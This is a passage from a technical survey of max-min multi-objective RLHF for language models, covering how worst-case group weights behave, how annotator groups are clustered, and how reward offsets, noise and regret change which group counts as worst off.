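Son and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, call it the equalizer rule and also show a case where equality isn't the best outcome. In a simulated maze with one item of the first type and three of the second, their agent collected 0.96 and 2.88 items on average. To equalize the totals, the agent would have to leave items of the second type behind, which wouldn't help it collect more of the first.

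Wang and colleagues found something similar with a language model. They trained three versions of Qwen 2.5-7B, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, then solved for the weights. At β = 0.1, the weight on humor was close to zero. The harmless version already scored well on humor, so the mixture didn't need the humorous one.

Equal weights don't generally produce equal rewards. They did in the three-response example only because the two groups' rewards mirrored each other. Another example has a uniform reference policy, β = 0.1, and two responses, A with rewards (1, 0) and B with rewards (0, 0.8). With equal weights, the policy produces A 73% of the time and the groups get 0.731 and 0.215. The worst-case weights are 0.432 and 0.568, and each group then gets 0.444. Shifting less than 0.07 of the weight to group two more than doubles its reward. A developer who guessed the weights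 could easily end up with a policy far from the max-min one, especially when β is small.

### How the KL penalty affects the weights

Son and colleagues state that weakening the KL penalty concentrates the weights on fewer objectives. In their experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness, a strong penalty left the two weights nearly equal, while a weak one moved most of the weight to harmlessness, which had the lower reward. Wang and colleagues also found that their three weights differed more at β = 0.1 than at β = 0.5. They suggest that a strong penalty keeps all the single-objective policies close to the reference policy, and so more similar to one another than they are under a weak penalty.

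This is an observation about particular runs, though, and in the exact solution a stronger penalty can instead concentrate the weights. In the two-response example, group one's worst-case weight falls from 0.43 at β = 0.1 to 0.32 at β = 1, and reaches zero at about β = 3.6. A very strong penalty holds the policy close to the reference policy, under which group one gets 0.5 and group two gets 0.4. The policy can hardly change this ranking, so the adversary puts all the weight on group two.

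Son and colleagues may have seen nearly equal weights under a strong penalty because the algorithm stopped before the weights had moved far from their starting values. It starts from equal weights and makes a limited number of updates, each of which is smaller when the penalty is stronger.

In their experiment, Wang and colleagues also shift each reward model's scores before solving, so that the log-partition function is zero whenever one objective has all the weight. Because the function is convex, it is at most zero for all other weightings. Unless the single-objective policies are all identical, it is negative for some weightings, so the solution gives weight to at least two objectives whatever the value of β. The shift changes the solution weights but not the rule for mixing policies once the weights are known.

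### Why the right weights may not be enough

Without the KL penalty, one can find the correct worst-case weights and still end up with a bad policy. Park and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent choosing among three actions whose rewards on the two objectives are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1).

The worst-case weights are one half each. At those weights the first two actions both score 1.5 and the third scores 1, so a standard algorithm picks either the first or the second. Either choice maximizes the weighted sum but scores 0 on one objective. The max-min policy picks each of the first two actions with probability one half, which gives an expected score of 1.5 on both objectives. This policy also maximizes the weighted sum, but so does every other mixture of the two actions, so the weights alone don't determine which mixture to use.

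The same example shows why the minimax theorem needs random policies. If the agent had to commit to a single action, its best choice would be the third, with a minimum of 1. No weighted sum would select that action, because one of the other two always scores at least 1.5. The two orders of play would have different values, 1 and 1.5, so they could not be swapped.

Park and colleagues solve the problem by adding a small reward for randomness, equal to the policy's entropy times a constant α. Each set of weights then has exactly one best policy. In the example, that policy picks each of the first two actions with probability 1/(2 + e^(−1/(2α))). At α = 0.1 this probability is 0.498, and the policy scores 1.498 on both objectives. Entropy is a special case of the KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, and the KL penalty also gives one best policy for each set of weights as long as its coefficient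 β is above zero. Park and colleagues prefer entropy because it requires no separate reference model, though anyone fine-tuning a language model already has one.

Their paper deals with agents that take many actions in sequence and accumulate reward for each objective over time. The argument has the same structure. For fixed weights, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the value of its best policy is a convex function of the weights. Their algorithm alternates between improving the agent for the current weights and adjusting the weights. It calculates each adjustment by briefly training about 20 copies of the agent with slightly different weights and measuring how the value changes.

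They tested the algorithm on a simulated traffic light at a crossing where more cars came from the north and south than from the east and west. Each road was an objective, with a reward that fell as its cars waited longer. The worst road had a return of −1,455, compared with −2,397 when the agent maximized the plain average over the four roads. The algorithm's final weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. All four are positive, so the theory predicts equal returns. The returns weren't quite equal, but their standard deviation was 175, compared with 937 for the plain average. When the weights were kept equal throughout training, the gap between the busy and quiet roads widened again.

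### Averaging before or after the minimum

So far the minimum has been over each group's average reward across all prompts and responses. One could also take it separately for each prompt, or for each individual response, as ensemble methods do. This choice matters for a minimum but not for a weighted sum, because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums.

Suppose two prompts are equally common, and ignore the KL penalty. On the first prompt, response A gives groups one and two rewards of (1, 0), B gives (0, 0.5), and C gives (0.2, 0.2), so group one gains more from its preferred response than group two does from its own. On the second prompt, A gives (0.5, 0), B gives (0, 1), and C again gives (0.2, 0.2).

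| Where the minimum applies | Policy on prompt 1 | Policy on prompt 2 | Average reward of each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All prompts together | Always A | Always B | 0.50 |
| Each prompt | A ⅓, B ⅔ | A ⅔, B ⅓ | 0.33 |
| Each response | Always C | Always C | 0.20 |

With one minimum over all prompts, each group gets its way where it cares most, and both do better on average than under the other rules. But group two gets nothing from the answers to the first prompt. A minimum for each prompt rules out this trade. A minimum for each response leaves only the weak compromise, as in the earlier comparison with ensembles. In general, for any given policy, the value can only go down as the minimum moves inward:

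$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\min_k r_k(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min_k \mathbb{E}_{y}[r_k(x,y)]\big] \;\le\; \min_k \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]$$

The derivation also depends on where the minimum is taken. With one minimum over all prompts, the adversary must choose a single set of weights, while a separate minimum for each prompt lets it choose new weights each time. If the minimum is taken for each response, no contest is needed, because the lowest of several scores is itself a reward function that ordinary RLHF can maximize.

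Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have names for the two ends of this range, which *AETDICE* (2026) describes as the field's two standard criteria. "Scalarized expected return" means averaging first and then applying a function such as the minimum, while "expected scalarized return" means applying the function first and then averaging. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends the first for someone who benefits from many runs of a policy and the second for someone who will experience only one. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about average performance, and a patient who will go through a treatment once.

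A chatbot's users fall somewhere between the company and the patient. Someone who asks it hundreds of questions may willingly trade a worse answer today for a better one tomorrow. But the trade works only if each group's members ask all the kinds of questions that the average covers. If nobody in group two ever asks the second prompt, the overall average for that group includes good answers that its members never see. For some objectives the trade makes little sense even for one user, since a harmless answer about cooking doesn't make up for a dangerous answer about medication.

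More than one of these rules may apply at once. Mertens and colleagues describe a company that assigns three workers to three tasks with different levels of toxic exposure. A large dose in one day, a high total over a month, and a high average over years are all harmful. They argue that existing methods handle only one timescale at a time, and that a responsible employer would have to consider them all.

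The choice also affects how easily a policy can learn. In the maze with two types of item, Park and colleagues compared their algorithm with one that maximizes the expected minimum. The agent trained with the second algorithm collected an average of only 0.64 items of the first type and 0.60 of the second, though the maze held three of the second. The minimum of the two totals stays at zero until the agent has found both types, which rarely happens early in training, so the agent goes a long time without positive feedback. The difference in objectives doesn't explain the low averages, because collecting everything is best under both.

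Published results don't always optimize and evaluate the same minimum. Son and colleagues optimize expected rewards for each block of text as the model writes it. One of their main measures, the worst-case win rate, compares the lowest reward of each finished response with the lowest reward of a response from the reference policy. A policy that alternates between two groups' favorite responses could do well on the lowest expected reward but badly on the worst-case win rate.

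## Finding the groups and learning a reward model for each

The max-min problem takes one reward model per group as given, so a developer must first decide who belongs to which group. The developer can use existing labels, such as annotators' countries, demographic categories or teams, or infer the groups from annotators' choices by grouping those who tend to choose alike.

Labels are simple to apply and make clear whom the method protects. A developer can check whether a labeled group appears in the data and recruit members if it doesn't. But people who share a label often disagree, and pooling then causes the same problem within the group. If half of a country's annotators want religious advice about grief and the other half want secular advice, the country's reward model will score the two about equally, and max-min training over countries will protect neither half. Inferred clusters can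 separate the two halves, but they have no names, and finding them usually requires several choices from each annotator.

### Clustering annotators by their choices

Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups with expectation-maximization (EM), a standard way to fit several models when nobody knows which data belong to which model. They start with K reward models and alternate between two steps. The E-step assigns each annotator h to the reward model that best explains that annotator's choices, D_h:

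$$u(h) = \arg\max_{u}\prod_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in D_h}\sigma\big(r_u(x,y_w)-r_u(x,y_l)\big)$$

The product is the probability that reward model r_u gives to all of the annotator's choices together. The M-step refits each reward model on the choices of the annotators now assigned to it, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss. If the refitting succeeds, neither step can make the overall fit worse, so the loop eventually converges, though possibly to a poor grouping.

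To test the loop, the team had GPT-4 simulate 60 annotators, 30 from each of two groups. They did this for three pairs of groups. In one pair, for example, one group wanted concise responses and the other wanted very informative ones. After the fourth iteration, every annotator was in the right cluster. The conditions were easy, because the groups were equally large, their instructions pulled in opposite directions, and the team set the algorithm to find two clusters.

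Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use a softer version called EM-DPO. It trains one policy per cluster with DPO, so the policies' implicit rewards take the place of reward models. Each annotator belongs to every cluster with some probability:

$$\gamma_{h,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_{j} P_k(\text{choice } j)}{\sum_{\ell}\eta_\ell \prod_{j} P_\ell(\text{choice } j)}$$

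Here η_k is the estimated share of annotators in cluster k, and P_k is the probability that cluster k's policy gives to a choice. The M-step weights each annotator's choices by γ when training the policies, then resets η_k to the average of γ over annotators.

Suppose there are two equally large clusters, and each choice an annotator makes has a probability of 70% under cluster one and 50% under cluster two. After one choice, the probability that the annotator belongs to cluster one is 58%. It rises to 84% after five choices and 99.9% after twenty. Hard assignment would put the annotator entirely in cluster one after a single choice. Soft assignment also depends on cluster size. If cluster one held only 20% of annotators, the probability after five choices would be just 57%, so members of small groups need to make more choices before the algorithm assigns a high probability to their own cluster.

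Both methods need the number of clusters as an input. *BA-DPO* (2026), which uses EM-DPO as a baseline, sets it to the number of annotator classes built into the data, but a developer with real annotators doesn't know that number. With too few clusters, a small group usually ends up inside a larger one, because the algorithm maximizes overall fit and a small group affects it little. With too many, some clusters have so few annotators that their reward models mostly fit noise, and max-min training may then optimize mainly for one of those models. A developer can compare different numbers of clusters on held-out choices, but separating a group that makes up 1% of annotators will barely change the result.

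EM's results also depend on its starting point. If all K policies start identical, they fit each annotator equally well, so every policy trains on the same data with the same weights and they never diverge. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore begin with groups from K-means, a simple clustering algorithm, and warn that EM remains sensitive to where it starts. They suggest that annotators' demographics could provide the initial groups, which EM would then revise using the annotators' choices, combining the two approaches.

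A bad first guess at the groups can look correct, because a large model can memorize the choices it trains on and then fit its own annotators' choices best whether or not those annotators belong together. *BA-DPO* guards against this by splitting each annotator's choices in half and scoring the policies on the half they haven't just trained on.

Some people fit no cluster well. Hard assignment still puts them in one, and max-min training protects that cluster's average preferences, which may be far from theirs. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably vary continuously, but they defend discrete types as a common approximation in economics and psychology that makes results easier to interpret and requires less data.

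*RE-PO* (2025) also uses EM, but it assumes one true preference rather than a different preference for each group. It estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be correct. If a fifth of annotators consistently preferred shorter responses, the method could only treat their choices as errors. When an annotator's estimated reliability is below one half, the formula counts their choice as evidence for the response they rejected.

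### An experiment with both labels and clusters

Chidambaram and colleagues also compared inferred clusters with country labels. They simulated users from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national survey results, with 15% from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. For each of 1,500 training users, they sampled answers to 32 questions from the country's distribution of answers and paired each with another answer, picked at random, as the rejected one. When a method produced several policies, they evaluated it for each country using the policy that suited that country best.

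| Training method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One policy per country label | 0.703 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.779 |
| EM-DPO clusters | 0.710 | 0.715 | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| K-means clusters | 0.702 | 0.718 | 0.747 | 0.765 |
| One policy for everyone | 0.681 | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.754 |

Accuracy was about the same with the clusters, the labels, and ordinary DPO on the pooled data. Averaged over the four countries, it ranged from 0.730 for pooling to 0.740 for labels. Britain, which had the fewest users, gained the most from separate policies, two to three percentage points. Because the team picked the best policy for each country afterward, the results don't show whether EM-DPO put users from the same country in the same cluster.

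EM-DPO produced larger reward margins between chosen and rejected answers than training on country labels did. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it found structure within the countries, but the simulation contains none, because all users from a country draw from the same distribution. A more likely explanation is that the EM-DPO policies moved farther from the reference policy, which increases the margins without making the ranking more accurate. The simulation also favors country labels, because real people from the same country have lasting differences that clusters could pick up and labels would miss.

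### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

Clustering requires knowing which choices came from the same person. Without that information, a comparison between A and B gives only the share of people who chose A. In the earlier example from Shirali and colleagues, where a minority finds a response offensive, nearly identical shares occurred with opposite rankings by average reward. Max-min requires even more information than the average does, because it depends on each group's reward.

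People with opposite preferences are especially hard to detect. In the Bradley-Terry model, σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so two people with exactly opposite rewards together look like two indifferent people. If 60% of annotators have some reward function and 40% have its negative, their pooled choices match those of a population in which 20% have that reward function and 80% are indifferent. This holds for every pair of responses, so more comparisons don't help. The two populations need very different policies, because pleasing the 20% doesn't make the indifferent people worse off, while the 60% and the 40% want opposite things. Chidambaram and colleagues use the even split, where every comparison comes out at 50%, to prove that one binary choice per person can't always reveal the distribution of preferences.

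#### Asking the same person again

The missing information can come from repeated questions. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let m(h) be annotator h's average answer if asked many times. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m(h) across annotators, and they prove that

$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person gives two different answers}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

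Take the earlier example in which 80 of 100 labelers choose A. Two labelers picked at random disagree 32% of the time, whether 80 firmly prefer A and 20 firmly prefer B or all 100 are undecided. But if we ask one labeler twice, the firm labelers never change their answers, while the undecided ones do so 32% of the time. Only the firm labelers give the developer a reason to look for groups. (The proof assumes that the two answers are independent once the annotator's type is fixed. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will look firmer than they are.)

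Repeated answers can't show how many people have no preference and pick an answer only because they must, so Saravanan and colleagues recommend letting annotators abstain. In simulations, they tested a rule for classifying disagreement on a question as noise, a reason to personalize or a sign of missing preferences. The rule did little better than chance with anonymous choices alone, and identified all three reliably only with both repeated answers and abstentions.

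Shirali and colleagues collect each person's choices on two different comparisons, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. They train a model to predict how likely one person is to make both choices, then apply it to a comparison paired with itself to estimate how much the chance of choosing response A varies between people. From that they approximate the variance in reward gaps and use it to correct the DPO loss. This moves the policy closer to the one that maximizes average reward, but it doesn't identify the groups.

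#### Choosing among three responses

Another solution is to have annotators choose among more than two responses. Suppose half of the annotators give three responses rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give −2, 0 and 2. The annotators split evenly on every pair, as they would if they were all indifferent. But when they choose among all three, they pick the response with reward 0 only 12% of the time, compared with 33% if they were indifferent.

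Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that the whole distribution of preferences can be learned if infinitely many people each choose once among three responses. Rewards must be linear in known features, the responses must vary enough in those features, and which responses people see must not depend on their preferences. Even then, the theorem recovers how common each type is, but the type of any one person who made a single choice remains uncertain.

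The team tested this with simulated users of three personality types. Two types, each with 30% of users, had exactly opposite preferences, and each user made one choice. When users chose between two options, EM-DPO's accuracy for the opposed types was 0.515 and 0.550, close to guessing. With three options, it rose to 0.584 for both, while accuracy for the remaining type fell slightly, from 0.651 to 0.634. Some of the improvement may come simply from a choice among three options carrying more information. EM-DPO still fell well short of policies trained on the true types, which reached between 0.710 and 0.773, though with more data.

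Many varied binary choices from each person would also work, and would even reveal individual reward functions. But Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number of choices needed from each person grows with the number of parameters in the reward model, which makes this impractical. Grouping people makes the problem manageable because the members of a group supply the data together.

#### Labels from every group

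In the richest data that Shirali and colleagues consider, every type of person judges every comparison. If all types agree, the odds that they chose A over B equal the product of their individual odds, which is the exponential of their summed reward gaps. Unanimous comparisons therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model for the summed reward, and a DPO-like loss on them learns the policy with the highest average reward. In a test with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text, this method raised the policy's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%.

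However, this loss doesn't use any comparison with disagreement. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss of this kind can use those comparisons and still guarantee finding the right policy. As a practical alternative, they fit a separate reward model for each type, which uses all the data, and then average the models. A developer could instead use the same models for max-min training.

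### When a group supplies little data

A separate reward model learns only from its own group's choices. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, argue that this undermines max-min training when the worst-off group is also small. They model the reward as linear, r_u(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), θ_u⟩, where φ lists d features of the prompt and response and θ_u lists group u's weights on them. With N_u comparisons from group u, a known result bounds the error in the estimated weights by roughly

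$$\|\hat\theta_u - \theta_u\| \;\lesssim\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{N_u}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. (The norm counts errors more heavily in directions that the group's data cover well, and the full bound has a small regularization term.) Cutting a group from 20% of a dataset to 1% makes this bound about 4.5 times as large. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the groups are known. If they weren't, clustering would suffer too: among 60 annotators, a group with a 1% share has less than one member.

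Their method, SharedRep-RLHF, has the groups share part of the reward model:

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

B is a matrix with K columns, each representing a trait that people may value, such as brevity. K here is the number of traits, not groups. All groups share B, and w_u gives group u's weights on the traits, which are nonnegative and sum to one. In practice, the team puts an extra linear layer, B, on top of a language model, followed by one output per group. The idea is to learn the traits from everyone's choices, so that only a few weights have to be learned from each group's own data.

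Mukherjee and colleagues state a bound like the one above for every group, but with N, the size of the whole dataset, in place of N_u. This bound is too strong. Their proof moves a group's error outside a sum over all groups, as if every group had the same error. Without that step, the argument only bounds the average error over the dataset, which the majority dominates. Data from other groups can improve the estimate of the shared matrix, but not of a group's own weights w_u. A group with no data would have arbitrary weights however much data the other groups supplied, so the stated bound can't be right.

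Sharing also restricts the reward models only if there are fewer traits than groups. With two groups and two traits, one column of B can hold the first group's θ and the other the second's, so the shared design can represent any pair of separate reward models. If the underlying language model stays frozen, the best-fitting pair is therefore the same for both designs. All of the team's experiments had two groups and at least two traits, so any gains must come from something other than the bound. They may come from the training process, since the majority's choices change B and therefore the minority's rewards, whereas a separate model for a tiny minority gets few updates.

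The team compared the two designs on simulated groups whose preferences partly overlapped. In the film-review task, with GPT-2, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. The other task used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the policy. Both groups gave 20% weight to correct answers, but the majority gave the remaining 80% to brevity and the minority to elaborate, step-by-step explanation. The table shows the minority's average score after max-min training with each kind of reward model.

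| Minority's share of data | Film reviews, separate | Film reviews, shared | GSM8K, separate | GSM8K, shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

For film reviews, the shared design did better at every minority share of the data, and its lead shrank from 0.097 to 0.052 as that share grew, as one would expect if scarce data were the problem. Max-min training with the true rewards gave the minority 0.808, so at a 1% share the shared design closed a little under half of the gap between the separate design and that result. The comparison somewhat favors the shared design, because the team chose its number of traits after seeing results for several values, and the separate design has no equivalent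 setting.

Shared reward models also helped the majority. Even when it supplied 99% of the data, the majority scored 0.693 with shared reward models and 0.445 with separate ones. This is probably because max-min training maximizes whichever reward is lowest, so a bad reward model for the minority can steer the policy toward responses that neither group wants.

The GSM8K results are harder to interpret. When the minority supplied 1% to 10% of the data, it scored much higher with shared models than with separate ones. The gain was largest at 5%, where sharing more than doubled its score. Separate models did better at 15% and 20%, but the rest of the table doesn't fit the explanation that they do better once a group has enough data. With separate models, the minority scored much worse at 5% than at 1%, and with shared models, its score tended to fall as its portion of the data grew. The reported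 uncertainties are at most 0.004, far smaller than these changes, so they probably don't include the variation between training runs. The results don't support using 15% as a threshold for switching to separate models.

In a third test, on dialogue, the minority cared only about helpfulness, while the majority gave 70% weight to harmlessness and 30% to helpfulness. At a 1% minority share, sharing raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. Because the majority was the worst-off group, sharing lowered the score that max-min training is supposed to raise.

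## Deciding which group is worst off

Max-min training depends on which group has the lowest reward, but choices between pairs of responses don't determine this. A reward model fits those choices equally well if a constant is added to all its scores. The constant doesn't affect the best policy under a weighted sum, but it can change the max-min policy. It can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Its value for each prompt depends on arbitrary details such as how the reward model was initialized.

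If the objective averages each group's reward over all prompts before taking the minimum across groups, only the average of a group's constants affects which group is worst off. The constant for every prompt matters if the minimum is taken separately for each prompt.

Suppose there is one prompt with three responses and no KL penalty.

| Response | Reward, group one | Reward, group two | Group two plus 0.5 |
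| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

With the original rewards, the max-min policy always chooses C, and each group gets 0.6. Adding 0.5 to group two's rewards fits that group's choices equally well. But always choosing C now seems to give group one 0.6 and group two 1.1, so the policy can raise the minimum by sometimes choosing A. The new max-min policy chooses A and C equally often, and both groups seem to get 0.8. On the original scale, group two's reward has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3.

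For any constant c between 0 and 1, the solution chooses A with probability c and C otherwise, so at c = 1 group two gets nothing. Negative constants favor group two in the same way, by mixing in B. If no change to a policy can raise one group's reward without lowering the other's, some constant makes it the max-min policy. An arbitrary constant therefore sets the tradeoff between the groups' rewards, just as a choice of weights would. This is a clear case of the problem An and Du (2026) warn about in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, that training objectives may encode normative commitments nobody intended.

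### Comparing levels and comparing gains

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished rules by the comparisons between people that they require. A utilitarian, who adds up welfare, has to compare gains and losses, for example whether group two gains more from a switch than group one loses. How well off each group was to begin with doesn't matter. An egalitarian who wants to help the worst off has to compare levels of welfare to identify them.

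Bradley-Terry rewards give differences but not absolute levels, so they are better suited to averaging across groups than to taking the minimum. Max-min over expected rewards also requires a common unit, because rescaling one group's rewards changes its expected reward unless that value is zero.

Shirali and colleagues turn this into an argument against max-min. They consider rules that score each response by combining the groups' rewards for it, and require the ranking of responses to stay the same whatever constant one adds to each group's rewards. They conclude that the rule must be a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant, which excludes max-min. (Strictly, the rule only has to rank responses as a weighted sum does. The exponential of a sum also passes the test.)

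The result doesn't cover rules that also use the rewards of other responses. If a developer measures each reward relative to the group's average over some set of responses, the constant cancels and taking the minimum across groups is meaningful again, but the outcome then depends on which responses are in the set. Shirali and colleagues trace the defects of the Borda count to the same kind of dependence.

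### How label noise changes the scale

The scale of a Bradley-Terry reward depends on how consistently people choose. If people choose with temperature T, they prefer one response to another with probability σ(Δ/T), where Δ is how much better they find it, and the fitted reward gap is Δ/T. Suppose two groups both find a response better by 2, but one has T = 1 and the other has T = 2. The first group chooses it 88% of the time and has a fitted gap of 2, while the second chooses it 73% of the time and has a fitted gap of 1.

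Careless answers have a similar effect. If a group would choose the better response 90% of the time but answers a fifth of the questions by tossing a coin, the rate falls to 82% and the fitted gap falls from 2.2 to 1.5. Even if everyone in the group prefers a response, its fitted gap can't exceed 2.2, because the coin tosses cap its share at 90%.

A group's labels may be noisier because of poor translation or confusing instructions, or because, as Saravanan and colleagues stress, the interface forces people without a preference to pick something. Disagreement within the group also compresses its rewards. None of this means its members care less. Asking them the same questions again doesn't do much to distinguish weak preferences from careless answering, since both lead people to change their answers often.

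Noise can affect how responses are ranked even when a single reward is fit to all users. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two types of user in which raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reverses DPO's ranking of two responses, although the users' average reward for each response stays the same.

### Choosing a zero point

One remedy is to measure each group's gain over the reference policy, J_k(π) − J_k(π_ref). The constant appears in both terms and cancels. This assumes that the reference policy is a fair starting point. If the reference policy already always chose A in the example above, any change would make group one worse off, so the max-min policy would keep choosing A and leave group two at 0.

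Chidambaram and colleagues instead use regret, which is how much less reward a group gets than it would from its own best policy, π_k*. They choose the policy whose highest regret is as low as possible, subject to a KL penalty. The constant cancels here too, and so does the Z_k(x) term when one writes the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does:

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_k^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_k^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

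A developer who has trained one policy per group with DPO can compute regret without any reward models. Regret can be negative, because π_k* maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, and a policy farther from the reference policy may earn more reward. Chidambaram and colleagues count negative regret as zero.

In their 2024 version, Chidambaram and colleagues explain why they don't just shift each group's lowest reward to zero and apply max-min. Suppose one user's rewards for three responses are 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and another's are 0, 10 and 1. Max-min picks the third response over the second because it raises the first user's reward from 0.01 to 0.02, even though it lowers the second user's from 10 to 1. Minimizing the highest regret puts almost all the probability on the second response. They consider this the better choice because the first user is nearly indifferent.

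That is convincing if the first user is nearly indifferent. But if the rewards are small because the user's answers were noisy, minimizing regret ignores someone who may care a great deal. Regret also doesn't show when a group has no good options. If the model writes a group's language badly, even the best policy for that group may be poor, and the group's regret will still be low.

The choice of measure changed which group was worst off in the team's experiment with simulated users from four countries. Under ordinary DPO on the pooled data, accuracy was lowest for Britain, and Mexico tied for the highest. But Mexico had by far the highest regret, at 3.18, compared with 0.78 for Britain and zero for Indonesia and Pakistan. Britain's regret may look small partly because its rewards covered a narrower range. The policy that suited Britain best had an average margin of 0.85 between chosen and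 rejected answers, compared with about 1.5 or more for the other countries.

Min-max regret training reduced Mexico's regret to 1.73 and the other three countries' to zero. In the experiment with simulated personalities, it lowered the highest regret from 4.14 under ordinary DPO to 3.44, a much smaller improvement.

Regret also depends on which policies are available. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a bound on regret for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another, whereas an accurate estimate of people's utilities does. A developer who changes the base model or β therefore has to recalculate each group's regret.

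Comparing groups by win rate avoids comparing their reward levels. A group's win rate is how often its members prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed alternative, such as the reference policy. It always lies between 0 and 1, and a developer can measure it directly, but max-min over win rates treats a 60% win rate as equally good for every group. Like the Borda count, a win rate also ignores how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

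Another option is to rescale each group's rewards so that its worst response scores 0 and its best scores 1. This removes differences in both level and scale, but it assumes that every group has the same amount at stake. In the example with the nearly indifferent user, max-min on the rescaled rewards would choose the third response 36% of the time to please that user. Another problem is that a language model's worst possible response is some string of gibberish, which the reward model has never scored.

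The measures react differently to noise. The example with responses A, B and C shows this, using a reference policy that chooses each equally often. Without noise, all five measures in the table below lead to always choosing C. Now suppose that noisy answers halve group two's fitted rewards, to 0, 0.5 and 0.3, although its members' preferences are as strong as before. The last column gives group two's reward on its true scale.

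| Measure | Resulting policy | Reward, group one | True reward, group two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted reward | B 38%, C 62% | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Gain over the reference policy | B 4%, C 96% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Win rate against the reference policy | B 4%, C 96% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Regret | A 29%, C 71% | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1 | Always C | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Noise brings a group's fitted rewards closer together. If zero is set at the bottom of the scale, this makes the group look badly off, and the policy favors it. Regret is measured from the top of the scale, so the same noise makes the group look well off and the policy neglects it. In this example, the reference policy's average lies near C, so noise hardly affects the two measures based on that average.

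### Setting a threshold

A developer can also choose the zero by deciding what score is good enough. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, transform each reward before adding it to the others. In the version that worked best, the transformed reward is

$$T(r) = \begin{cases}\log(r-\tau+1) & \text{if } r > \tau\\ b\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau\end{cases}$$

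where τ is the threshold and b sets how heavily scores below it count. Improvements above τ matter less and less, so a very helpful answer can't easily make up for a harmful one.

They tested this on Gemma 2B, transforming the harmlessness reward and leaving helpfulness alone. After trying a few settings, they chose b = 2 and τ = 0. A larger Gemma model then compared the responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. It preferred the new model's responses for harmlessness in 75% of the comparisons that had a winner, though going by the reported scores, more than half of all comparisons were ties. Helpfulness was about the same, at 52%. With b = 1, which removed the extra penalty for low scores, helpfulness dropped sharply because the model often avoided answering.

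The threshold τ has no fixed meaning for a reward model trained on pairs, because the training depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 1 to every score leaves those differences unchanged but has the same effect as lowering τ by 1, so τ = 0 may be strict for one reward model and lax for another. If the added constant differs between prompts, τ = 0 may also be strict for some prompts and lax for others. A developer could fix this by asking people which individual responses are acceptable and setting τ to match. To use such thresholds in max-min training over groups, the developer would also have to assume that "acceptable" means the same to each group.

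### Can entropy identify the worst-off group?

Mukherjee and colleagues, whose SharedRep-RLHF method lets groups share part of a reward model, state a result that would identify the worst-off group without comparing groups' reward levels. According to their Lemma 4.1, the group with the lowest reward under the max-min policy is the one whose own best policy π_u* has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability most evenly over responses.

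The entropy of a group's best policy can't in general determine whether that group is worst off. Adding a constant to a group's rewards leaves its best policy, and therefore the entropy, unchanged, because the normalizer Z_u(x) absorbs the constant. But a large enough constant can make any group the worst off or the best off.

The error enters where the proof rewrites the group's objective. As in the derivation of the worst-case weights, the penalized reward splits into two terms:

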